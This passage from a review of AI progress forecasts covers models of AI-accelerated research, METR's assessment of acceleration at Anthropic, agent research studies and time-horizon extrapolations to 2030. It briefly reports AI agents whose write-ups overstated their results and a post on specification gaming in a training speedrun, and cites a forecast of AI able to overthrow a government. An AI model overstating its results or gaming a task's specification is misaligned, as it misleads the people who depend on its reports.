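Doubling only the labour then makes algorithmic progress just 1.4 times as fast. Models also improve because companies train them with more compute, and faster researchers don't speed up that growth in compute. Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace of progress, which implies that they normally account for half to two-thirds of it.

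| Researchers' productivity | Pace of algorithmic progress | Overall pace if algorithms are half of progress | Overall pace if they are two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 1.3 times | 1.15 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 6.25 times | 2.5 times | 1.75 times | 2 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times | 2.3 times |

Making researchers 1.7 times as productive therefore speeds up progress by only 15% to 20%. Researchers would have to be about four to six times as productive to make progress 1.7 times as fast.

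Keeping up the new pace takes even more research labour, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Labour then has to grow faster than before just to stop progress from slowing again. Cotra very roughly guesses that doubled progress at Anthropic would by now require researchers to be about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own productivity gain at about 12 times.

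That agreement is weak support, because people may be thinking of the tasks AI does best, including many they would not have done without it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposed that a third party survey the staff, and that Anthropic say clearly if it thought its own survey mostly captured "vibes".

### When would progress run away?

Progress can speed up once and then settle at the new pace. It will keep accelerating by itself only if each improvement adds more research output than the next one requires.

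Suppose that each improvement takes twice as much research as the one before, and the first takes six months. If each one makes research 2.2 times as productive, the next two take 5.5 and 5 months, and an unlimited number of improvements would fit into five and a half years. If each one makes research only 1.8 times as productive, the next two take 6.7 and 7.4 months, and progress slows.

The general condition follows from the equation that Whitfill and colleagues used for algorithmic progress, with total research output R as the input and A as the level of AI technology:

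growth of A ∝ R^λ / A^β

As before, λ measures how much extra research helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does some of the research, so that R rises by e% whenever A rises by 1%, growth is proportional to A^(λe − β), so it accelerates only if λe is greater than β.

Most models of this loop treat research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates gains in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from gains in efficiency, the amount of research AI does per unit of compute on those tasks.

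Efficiency gains alone eventually stop helping, because people still have to do the tasks that AI can't. With the values in Tadepalli's model, free and unlimited AI labour on a fifth of all research tasks would multiply research output by at most 1.8, and on half of the tasks by at most about six. Capability gains alone aren't enough either, because a company with a fixed number of chips would spread the same AI labour over more tasks.

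In the long run, e is therefore the smaller of two numbers, and runaway growth requires both of these ratios to be above one:

efficiency returns = λη / β

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

When A rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. The last symbol, σ, measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another.

Tadepalli estimates capability returns at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), using METR's time horizons and the spread of task lengths. The estimate for efficiency returns is 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). When each input was drawn from its plausible range, 49% of simulations produced runaway growth. That figure reflects poor measurement more than the odds of runaway growth, because the result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that differ by a factor of ten. None of the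 simulations in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth produced runaway growth, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute that experiments need. A thousand AI researchers could propose a thousand training runs in an afternoon, but somebody would have to find the chips to run them. In a later post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that includes them:

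software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

If experimental compute stayed fixed, only research labour could feed back into faster progress, and both returns would fall to 55% of their original values. Capability returns would still be 1.9, but efficiency returns would be 0.59, well below the level needed for runaway growth. This calculation roughly combines two models and assumes that the original estimates cover labour and compute together. Even so, it shows that the case for an explosion depends heavily on whether AI labour can replace experiments.

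AI might partly get round the limit by choosing better experiments, running smaller ones, or stopping bad ones early. Companies are also still buying chips, and experimental compute is growing several-fold a year. With that growth, AI labour could keep progress well above its old pace, even if progress could never keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The most direct evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks at the company and was equal to about two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. Anthropic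 gave METR free tokens but no payment.

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

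METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training, but researchers told METR of "signs of life". Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

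Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers. According to Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

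Anthropic also wrote in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. The threshold is twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by July.

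### Was it AI, and did it speed up horizons?

A one-off jump might explain part of the acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a jump at Claude Mythos Preview and progress 1.63 times as fast afterwards, which fitted quite well. The distinction between a jump and a faster pace matters for forecasts because a jump may not happen again.

Mowshowitz argues that a jump with no change of pace is plausible only if one looks just at released models. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. This is a fair reply to the claim that there was only a jump, but in dprkay's version progress is also faster after the jump. The higher estimate also depends on models that outsiders can't test.

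Tadepalli questions how much of the faster pace to attribute to AI labour. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experimental compute could still have grown faster. If AI made researchers K times as productive, Anthropic would have had good reason to give them K times as much compute for experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, progress would then be K^0.55 × K^0.45, or K times as fast, and labour would account for 55% of the speedup. Applied to METR's 80%, that leaves 44% for AI labour and 36% for compute.

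This division assumes that Anthropic could get more compute at a constant price, but chips are scarce, and compute for experiments has to come from training, customers or new purchases. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, Tadepalli checked this assumption and found that AI's share would return to 80% only if the price of an extra unit of compute rose about 2.5 times with each doubling. Tadepalli's argument therefore seems strong, though the exact shares depend on how Anthropic divided its compute, which METR could not publish. If the argument is right, the acceleration will weaken when compute growth slows.

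Time horizons are an even better reason for caution. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that horizons correlate well with Anthropic's index, with steady gains on the index corresponding to exponential growth in horizons. If progress had become 1.9 times as fast, the doubling time would have fallen from 109 days to 57, and the time horizon would have grown from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours to more than 400 hours a year later.

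METR instead measured 27 hours, and the doubling time had hardly changed. The new tasks are harder, and Anthropic has better models than it has released, but those differences would have to explain a factor of 15. Perhaps the index overstates the acceleration, or AI's help has replaced growth that reinforcement learning no longer provides. AI's contribution to AI research has not yet visibly shortened the doubling time of horizons.

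### Tests on research tasks

Experiments avoid some of the problems of company data. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours of active working time to make a script run faster. The script fine-tunes a model, which means giving an existing model further training. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

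Random assignment makes this better evidence than asking staff how productive they feel. But everyone had an AI model, so the pilot measures only what the newer model added, not the total effect of AI. The task also had one measurable goal, which suits agents well. Even if the same gain applied to all research, overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast, by Cotra's reasoning.

Agents do much worse when they have to come up with the idea. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, an Epoch AI study from October 2026, Owen concludes that it cannot yet. Two models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to try to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but already knew of the method, so their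 results are weak evidence about the ability to invent one.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on whole research projects. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished conference papers. The agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, further credits for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results as they would any conference submission.

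The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas close to the authors' own. They tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, treated weak negative results as findings, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, so a bigger budget would probably not have helped.

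The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a very small sample. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw nearly all of the same failures, so the choice of model or scaffold probably didn't cause them.

These failures are compatible with METR's findings at Anthropic, where people still choose the ideas and AI does much of the engineering, but they limit how far the loop can go. In Tadepalli's model, a tenfold gain in research output requires AI to do at least 59% of research tasks, even if its labour is free. Beyond some point, AI can speed up research further only if it gets better at the choices that Kirgis and colleagues' agents made badly.

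Newer models show some progress on such choices. In the LessWrong post *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, three models tried to make a small image classifier train faster. Fable beat the record by training on smaller images at first. The other two models considered this but never tried it, and got most of their roughly 23% improvement by shortening the training schedule. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It also judged that Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

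### Superhuman AI researchers in 2027?

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, has turned METR's assessment into a forecast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI is progressing 1.7 times as fast as it used to. This roughly matches METR's figures, since 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9 is 0.72, which gives a speed of 1.72.

They forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. At that point, a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. The table shows their methods. "Research taste" is skill at choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results.

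| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, if software alone can sustain an explosion | some time in 2027 |
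| The group's existing model, filtered to match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

Unlike the other methods, the filtered model selects from many possible futures simulated by the group's full model, each with different assumptions about things like how fast ideas get harder to find. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026, and checked when a superhuman researcher appeared in them. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the date moved later.

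All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median forecast of about the end of 2028 for a superhuman researcher.

Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the new evidence hardly fits their model. Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the model had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7-fold by November 2026 at under 4%. The filtered forecast therefore relies on the few simulations with the most extreme assumptions. If the model were trustworthy, METR's report would have to be at least 24 times as likely with such a speed-up as without one to make the two equally probable. But Lifland and colleagues conclude that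 the model was wrong, and if so, its February 2027 date doesn't deserve much weight either.

The simple methods avoid that problem, and several are cautious in that they ignore any further speed-up from automation. But they draw on much of the same evidence, including Anthropic's internal data and its employees' impressions, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The starting figure is also uncertain. If progress is 1.3 times as fast, the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be about 1.2-fold. Even if the overall figure of 1.9 is right, the contribution would be about 1.4-fold if the credit is divided as Tadepalli divides it.

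The weakest step is from faster engineering to better judgement. Extending the growth of research taste assumes that judgement will keep improving at its recent pace, but the studies by Owen and by Kirgis and colleagues found large failures of judgement only months before the forecast. Newer models may do better, but nobody has repeated either test with models that could have produced the acceleration METR describes. Repeating them would help to show whether AI is taking over the hard parts of research or only speeding up the easy parts. If it is taking over the hard parts, the doubling time of horizons should fall well below 3.6 months during 2027, unless a shortage of compute slows progress.

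## What do the trends give for 2030 at different rates?

If time horizons double every 14 months from now on, the best agents will have a 50% horizon of nearly two working months at the end of 2030. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the figure is about 170 work-years. Both results come from the same formula, which starts from the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 and runs for 49 months:

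horizon at the end of 2030 = 27 hours × 2^(49 / doubling time in months)

| Doubling time | Basis | Doublings | 50% horizon at the end of 2030 | Reaches a working month | Reaches a work-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | long-run pace, halved by slower compute growth | 3.5 | about 300 hours | December 2029 | early 2034 |
| 7 months | METR's original long-run trend | 7 | about 3,500 hours (1.7 work-years) | June 2028 | mid-2030 |
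| 4.3 months | models since 2023 | 11.4 | about 36 work-years | October 2027 | February 2029 |
| 3.6 months | pace in November 2026 | 13.6 | about 170 work-years | September 2027 | October 2028 |

Each row is an illustration, not a prediction, and assumes that one pace lasts for four years. Over that time, small differences in pace lead to very large differences in the horizon. The last two doubling times differ by only three weeks, but the resulting horizons differ by a factor of 4.6. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023, 107 to 161 days, gives horizons from 8 to more than 200 work-years.

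The pace could also change before 2030. Suppose horizons double every 3.6 months until the end of 2027, and then growth in compute falls from fourfold to twofold a year. Horizons would reach about five work-years by the end of 2030 if the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth stays at its 2026 level, and about one work-year at the older ratio. A slowdown starting in 2028 would therefore remove at least 97% of the 170 work-years in the bottom row.

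### How much does the starting level matter?

An error in the starting level shifts every date by a fixed number of doublings. The factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found for a systematic error in human times shifts them by 1.2 doublings. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays them by 2 to 2.6 doublings. The table also includes the 12-fold gap between METR's tasks and OpenAI's real assignments, which equals 3.6 doublings.

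| Doubling time | Horizon in 2030 from 27 hours | If the true start is 2.3 times lower | At 80% success (a fifth as long) | On real assignments (a twelfth as long) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 300 hours | 130 hours | 61 hours | 25 hours |
| 7 months | 1.7 work-years | 1,500 hours | 690 hours | 290 hours |
| 4.3 months | 36 work-years | 16 work-years | 7 work-years | 3 work-years |
| 3.6 months | 170 work-years | 73 work-years | 34 work-years | 14 work-years |

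Shortening the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 months adds 6.6 doublings by the end of 2030, more than any of these corrections removes. Even the ratio of 33 that Naam calculated for OpenAI equals only five doublings.

Together, though, the corrections can add a delay of about seven doublings for someone who wants 80% success on real assignments and thinks METR's starting level is 2.3 times too high. Seven doublings take just over two years at the November pace and slightly more than four years at seven months per doubling. At the slower pace, agents at the end of 2030 would do about as well by this stricter standard as today's agents do on METR's tasks at 50% success.

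### What would a work-year cost?

A person paid $120 an hour earns $240,000 in a work-year. An agent's run for the same work would cost $7,200 at 3% of the human cost, which is the estimate for successful runs on METR's tasks. The table shows how that $7,200 would change over four years.

| Cost ratio | Ratio after four years | Agent's bill for a work-year |
|---|---|---|
| falls threefold a year | 0.04% | $89 |
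| stays flat | 3% | $7,200 |
| rises threefold a year | 243% | $583,000 |

If the ratio falls or stays flat, any work-year task that agents can do will be cheap to run, and checking the work will cost far more than the run. At 15% of human pay, reviewing a year's work would cost $36,000. Stakenborg's limit of four hours' pay would reduce that to $480, but four hours is too short to review a year's worth of code properly.

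Work that agents become able to do could cost more than hiring a person only if the ratio of agent cost to human cost rises. If the ratio tripled every year, it would pass 100% in January 2030, and tasks of any length that agents first reached after then would at first cost more to give to an agent than to a person. How much work this affects depends on how far time horizons have grown by then.

| Doubling time | Cost ratio when agents first reach a work-year | Longest task that agents can do for less than human pay when they first reach it |
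|---|---|---|
| 14 months | not reached by 2030 | 180 hours |
| 7 months | 160% | 1,200 hours |
| 4.3 months | 35% | 6.5 work-years |
| 3.6 months | 23% | 22 work-years |

A work-year task becomes possible but unaffordable by 2030 under only one combination in the table, a seven-month doubling time with a tripling cost ratio. Agents would first manage such a task in mid-2030, for about $385,000. With the two faster doubling times, employers would never have to pay $583,000, because they could keep using agents from 2028 or 2029 that did the same job for $56,000 to $83,000. With a 14-month doubling time, agents couldn't do the task by 2030 at any price.

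The period when agents cost more than humans might also be short. The price of a given capability falls over time, and if it falls by a factor of three each year, the $385,000 bill would match human pay after about five months. Failed runs raise the cost. If an agent needs two attempts on average, the ratio of agent cost to human pay passes 100% in mid-2029 instead of January 2030.

On METR's tasks the cost ratio stayed flat while horizons grew from minutes to hours, so the case in which the ratio rises has the least support. But nobody has comparable data for tasks that take weeks, where an agent has far more of its own earlier work to reread.

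### What does a horizon of many work-years mean?

Nobody can time people on tasks of this length at a useful scale. Having two people attempt each of 50 one-year tasks would take 100 work-years and cost $24 million in wages. The results would take at least a year to arrive, and in a year horizons would grow tenfold at the November pace. METR (2026) already relied mostly on estimates for tasks of eight hours or more.

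METR calls speculation about the effects of horizons of months or years "fraught", partly because it has no precise definition of the set of tasks its suite is drawn from. People could reasonably extend the suite to longer tasks in different ways and get quite different trends.

When a task can't be split among agents, an agent's speed also limits how much work it can finish by a given date. Suppose an agent works three times as fast as a person, day and night. It would take 48 days to finish a task of 1.7 work-years, nearly three years for one of 36 work-years, and about 13 years for one of 170 work-years. An agent released in 2030 couldn't finish the longest task before 2043, so nobody could observe a horizon of 170 work-years in 2030 on work that has to be done in sequence. A horizon that long could only be read off a fitted curve or refer to work shared among many agents.

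Longer tasks are easier to divide among several people. Cotra points out that people can hardly share the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on everything before it. A simple browser game takes a day to write and has separable parts, but the parts keep affecting one another. A month-long project often goes faster if someone writes a design document and different people build parts such as the checkout and the inventory pages. Cotra finds it hard to name a task that intrinsically takes a year, but suggests that a mathematician working on one hard conjecture might be an example.

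If every large project could be divided into 80-hour pieces, agents could take on projects of any size once they could do 80-hour tasks reliably. At an 80% success rate, they would reach that point around the start of 2028 at the November pace, in spring 2028 at 4.3 months per doubling, in early 2029 at seven months and in 2031 at 14. The three faster cases all get there well before the end of 2030, and the difference between 1.7 and 170 work-years would then matter much less in practice.

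An 80% success rate is only enough if someone notices the failures. A work-year contains 25 80-hour tasks, and the chance that all of them succeed on the first attempt is 0.4%. If tests catch every failure and each retry is as likely to work as the first attempt, the project needs about 31 runs on average instead of 25. Cotra expects agents to have an advantage in managing such projects, because they are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than human teams do. But people on a project also benefit from an intuitive sense of the whole, which written records don't fully capture.

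*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) describes the open-source Craft suite, a project that set out in autumn 2026 to reimplement 12 commercial programs, including Photoshop, Excel and AutoCAD. In 12 days, agents and a large number of human contributors produced 2.6 million lines of code, with AI tools credited on at least 61% of the changes. Someone writing 100 lines every working day would need about a century to write that much. Yet the project's own roadmaps class nine of the programs as alpha versions and three as even earlier, with a median rating of 50% ready for real work. Agents can evidently produce code on the scale of many work-years without completing a task of that length.

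Cotra's colleague proposed measuring tasks by the calendar time a large team would need. According to Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence, this would have made little difference so far, because METR's tasks ran from one second to about 20 hours, and a team would hardly finish those sooner than one person. A team would save more time on longer projects. Suppose it also needs 20 hours for a 20-hour task, but only two months, or 320 working hours, for a project that would take one person a year. Moving from the task to the project takes 6.6 doublings in one person's time but only four in team time. If agents' horizons doubled every seven months in team time, they would reach the year-long project in 28 months, rather than the 47 needed if they doubled at that rate in one person's time.

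The horizon would then seem to accelerate when measured in one person's hours, even though agents were improving at a steady pace. Nguyen and Fithian found the same kind of distortion on tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. But team time would be harder to measure, since METR would have to hire whole teams or rely on estimates of how they would perform.

### How do published projections compare?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of evidence for policymakers, extends the 80% horizon from about 30 minutes with a doubling time of seven months. It concludes that agents could complete tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. Starting at the end of 2025, this rate gives 58 hours at the beginning of 2030 and 190 hours, or nearly five working weeks, at the end of that year, so "several days" fits the beginning of 2030 better.

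With the same doubling time, starting from November 2026 gives an 80% horizon of 580 to 860 hours at the end of 2030, three to four and a half times as long. The horizon is longer because growth in 2026 was faster than the seven-month trend. According to the review, an 80% success rate is probably too low for autonomous use in many professions, and reaching a high enough rate may require further innovation.

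*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) extends the same trend and describes AI in 2030 as 200 times more capable than GPT-5. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, so a horizon 200 times as long would be about 83 hours, in line with the safety review. The multiple applies only to task length, not to general capability.

The safety review also includes four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and describes all of them as plausible. In one, progress continues at its recent pace and AI can do many professional computer tasks that take people a month. The seven-month row gives a similar result, 290 hours, after allowing for the gap between METR's tasks and real assignments. In the two most extreme scenarios, progress stalls after 2025 or AI matches people at all cognitive work. Progress did not stall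 right after 2025, but it could still stall later.

Malo and colleagues made the most detailed projection. They fitted two straight lines to the logarithm of METR's time horizons, one for leading models since 2023 and one for leading models since 2019. Following METR's rule, they left out any model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours. They calculated when each line would reach a given task length.

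| Milestone | Trend since 2023 | Trend since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| working week (40 hours), 50% success | December 2026 | November 2027 |
| working month (167 hours), 50% success | September 2027 | November 2028 |
| working month, 80% success | September 2028 | August 2030 |
| work-year (2,000 hours), 80% success | January 2030 | August 2032 |

On the faster line, the horizon doubles every 129 days and reaches about 35 hours in late November 2026, not far above the 27 hours METR reported on its newer tasks. The working-month dates also closely match the two fastest rows of the first table.

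To see how uncertain the dates were, Malo and colleagues refitted the lines to 10,000 random samples of the models. For a working month at 50% success, the middle 90% of the results ran from April 2027 to February 2028. This range reflects how much the date depends on which models are in the data, but not uncertainty about METR's tasks or the possibility that the pace will change.

Their check on past data shows how large that omission can be. They fitted a line to only the leading models from 2023 and 2024, then compared it with the next eight leading models. All eight had longer horizons than the line predicted, by a median factor of 3.6. At a doubling time of 129 days, that is an error of nearly eight months in predictions that reached little more than a year ahead.

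## How do forecasters handle the uncertainty, and how have they fared?

Malo and colleagues' test line was too low for all eight models that came after it. Resampling would have given little warning of this, because it only draws again from the models already in the data. A forecast to 2030 can fail because the data are noisy, because the growth curve changes shape, or because a war, a funding collapse or an agreed pause interrupts progress. Forecasters handle these problems differently, and many published ranges account only for noisy data.

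### Noise, curves and events

METR's resampling of tasks and Malo and colleagues' resampling of models account only for noise. The resulting ranges narrow as data accumulate, but adding another hundred tasks would not reduce uncertainty about the supply of chips in 2029.

Forecasters who are unsure which curve the trend will follow can run several and weight each one. Lifland and Jurkovic, for example, let some simulated time horizons grow exponentially, others faster and a few more slowly. The weights are mostly judgement, because quite different curves fit the past data almost equally well.

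Past data are even less useful for predicting wars and pauses. A forecaster can guess how likely they are or make the forecast conditional on their not happening. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a conditional forecast in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Dwarkesh Patel, 2026). He sees a 1 in 3 chance that an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year, "absent any slowing down". If there were a 1 in 4 chance of a slowdown that would prevent such an AI, the unconditional chance would be 1 in 4.

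A resampled range can leave out a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose resampling gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 4 months. The forecaster also sees a 25% chance that slower compute growth will double the doubling time from the start of 2028, and a 15% chance that a pause or crash will stop progress at that point.

| What happens | Chance | 50% horizon at the end of 2030, from 27 hours in November 2026 |
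|---|---|---|
| the present pace continues | 60% | 66 to 400 work-years |
| the doubling time rises to 7.2 months in 2028 | 25% | about 5 work-years |
| progress stops at the start of 2028 | 15% | about 330 hours |

The top of the resampled range is six times the bottom. The middle 80% of the forecaster's full distribution runs from 330 hours to about 250 work-years, a factor of 1,500. Smaller chances of a slowdown or a stop would narrow the wider range, but the resampled range is computed with both chances set to zero.

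### What each method is good for

Fitted trends need few assumptions, and new data can soon prove them wrong, so they work best for a year or two ahead. They are least reliable when the data cover only a few months. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, calculated that Anthropic's revenue had recently grown at an annualised 8,400%, but warned that the figure came from a very short period. At that rate, Anthropic's revenue would equal the world's present GDP in early 2028. Annualised revenue would also have risen from $47 billion in May to about $140 billion by August, but Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion annualised.

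Simulation models, such as the one behind the AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast, break progress into separate inputs. A forecaster can change one input and see how far the forecast date moves, which helps show which disagreements matter. But many inputs are judgements, and uncertainty about them can multiply. In Cotra's model of Anthropic's speed-up, for example, a range of two to three times for algorithmic progress becomes four to nine times for research labour.

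Expert panels average out individual mistakes, but not mistakes that everyone makes. Their forecasts also depend heavily on the wording of the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field for the research organisation RAND. Language models wrote most of the first draft, and people directed, checked and revised it. The review cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines, but 69 years is a long time for adoption. A year earlier, the same survey had put the first date at 2060.

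Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, seem better suited to estimating the chance of a war or a new law than the slope of a technical trend. Their estimates could therefore supply the probabilities of such events, which a fitted curve leaves out.

A scenario such as *AI 2027* describes one possible future in detail. That exact future is very unlikely, but a scenario helps people plan and contains dated predictions that anyone can check. Sarma and colleagues recommend using AI forecasts in general for planning, as defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. They also recommend deciding in advance which observations should change the plan, such as AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research.

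That threshold may not be far off. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Leading work may not mean automating it, so the 26% isn't directly comparable to the threshold.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Cotra's January forecast of a 24-hour horizon at the end of 2026 came with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. From a starting point of five hours, the three figures correspond to these doubling times:

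| Forecast | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 20th percentile | 15 hours | 8.2 months |
| median | 24 hours | 5.7 months |
| 80th percentile | 40 hours | 4.3 months |

Even the forecast's 80th percentile only matched METR's estimate of the pace since 2023. The fastest estimate, a doubling every 89 days for models from 2024 on, would have given a horizon of about 110 hours. The forecast's three figures fit a bell curve on a logarithmic scale well, and that curve would put the chance of a horizon above 100 hours below 1%.

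Seven weeks later, Cotra's best guess for December had risen to more than 100 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of 12 hours in February, already half the January forecast, and could solve most of METR's longest tasks at least some of the time. Besides the browser and the C compiler, agents had converted a large game to run on a new system. With ten months left, Cotra no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks in December.

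Cotra didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. It was weak evidence of a faster trend, because at the old doubling time of seven months, the horizon in February would have been a little over six hours, within METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The browser and the compiler were also weak evidence, because they were far better specified than METR's tasks. To get from 12 hours to 100 in ten months, the horizon would have had to double about every 3.3 months.

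In November, Kinniment and colleagues measured horizons of up to 27 hours. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, as they found, the figure would reach about 35 hours by the end of the year. The January forecast looks good against that figure, while the March guess was about three times too high. But METR used new, harder tasks, which Cotra had thought it might struggle to build. Extrapolating from results on the older tasks at the same pace gives 54 hours by November, which is above the January range but still well short of the 100 hours guessed in March.

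### Eighteen months of forecasts

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with what had happened by October. Some of the forecasts came from LEAP, a forecasting panel that Todd joined in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
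| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above the average of every group | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | most forecasters: 3 hours | reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
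| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | about $65 billion |
| AI solves a major open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | more than 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests that a good rule would have been to expect anything they promised in six months to take 6 to 18 months. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment.

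Todd's own forecasts were more mixed than the table suggests. Todd forecast an 80% horizon of six hours at the end of 2026, which seemed on track, and revenue of $225 billion for the leading companies, which may prove too high. Three of Todd's formal forecasts were within their stated ranges and two were much too low. The largest error was on mathematics, where Todd had given a 7% chance of such a solution by December 2027.

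The timing of the review exaggerates the pattern. By October 2026, AI could already have passed a forecast for the end of the year, proving it too low, but it was too early to prove one too high, which is why Todd's revenue forecast was still open. Timing doesn't explain errors as large as 32% against 94%, however.

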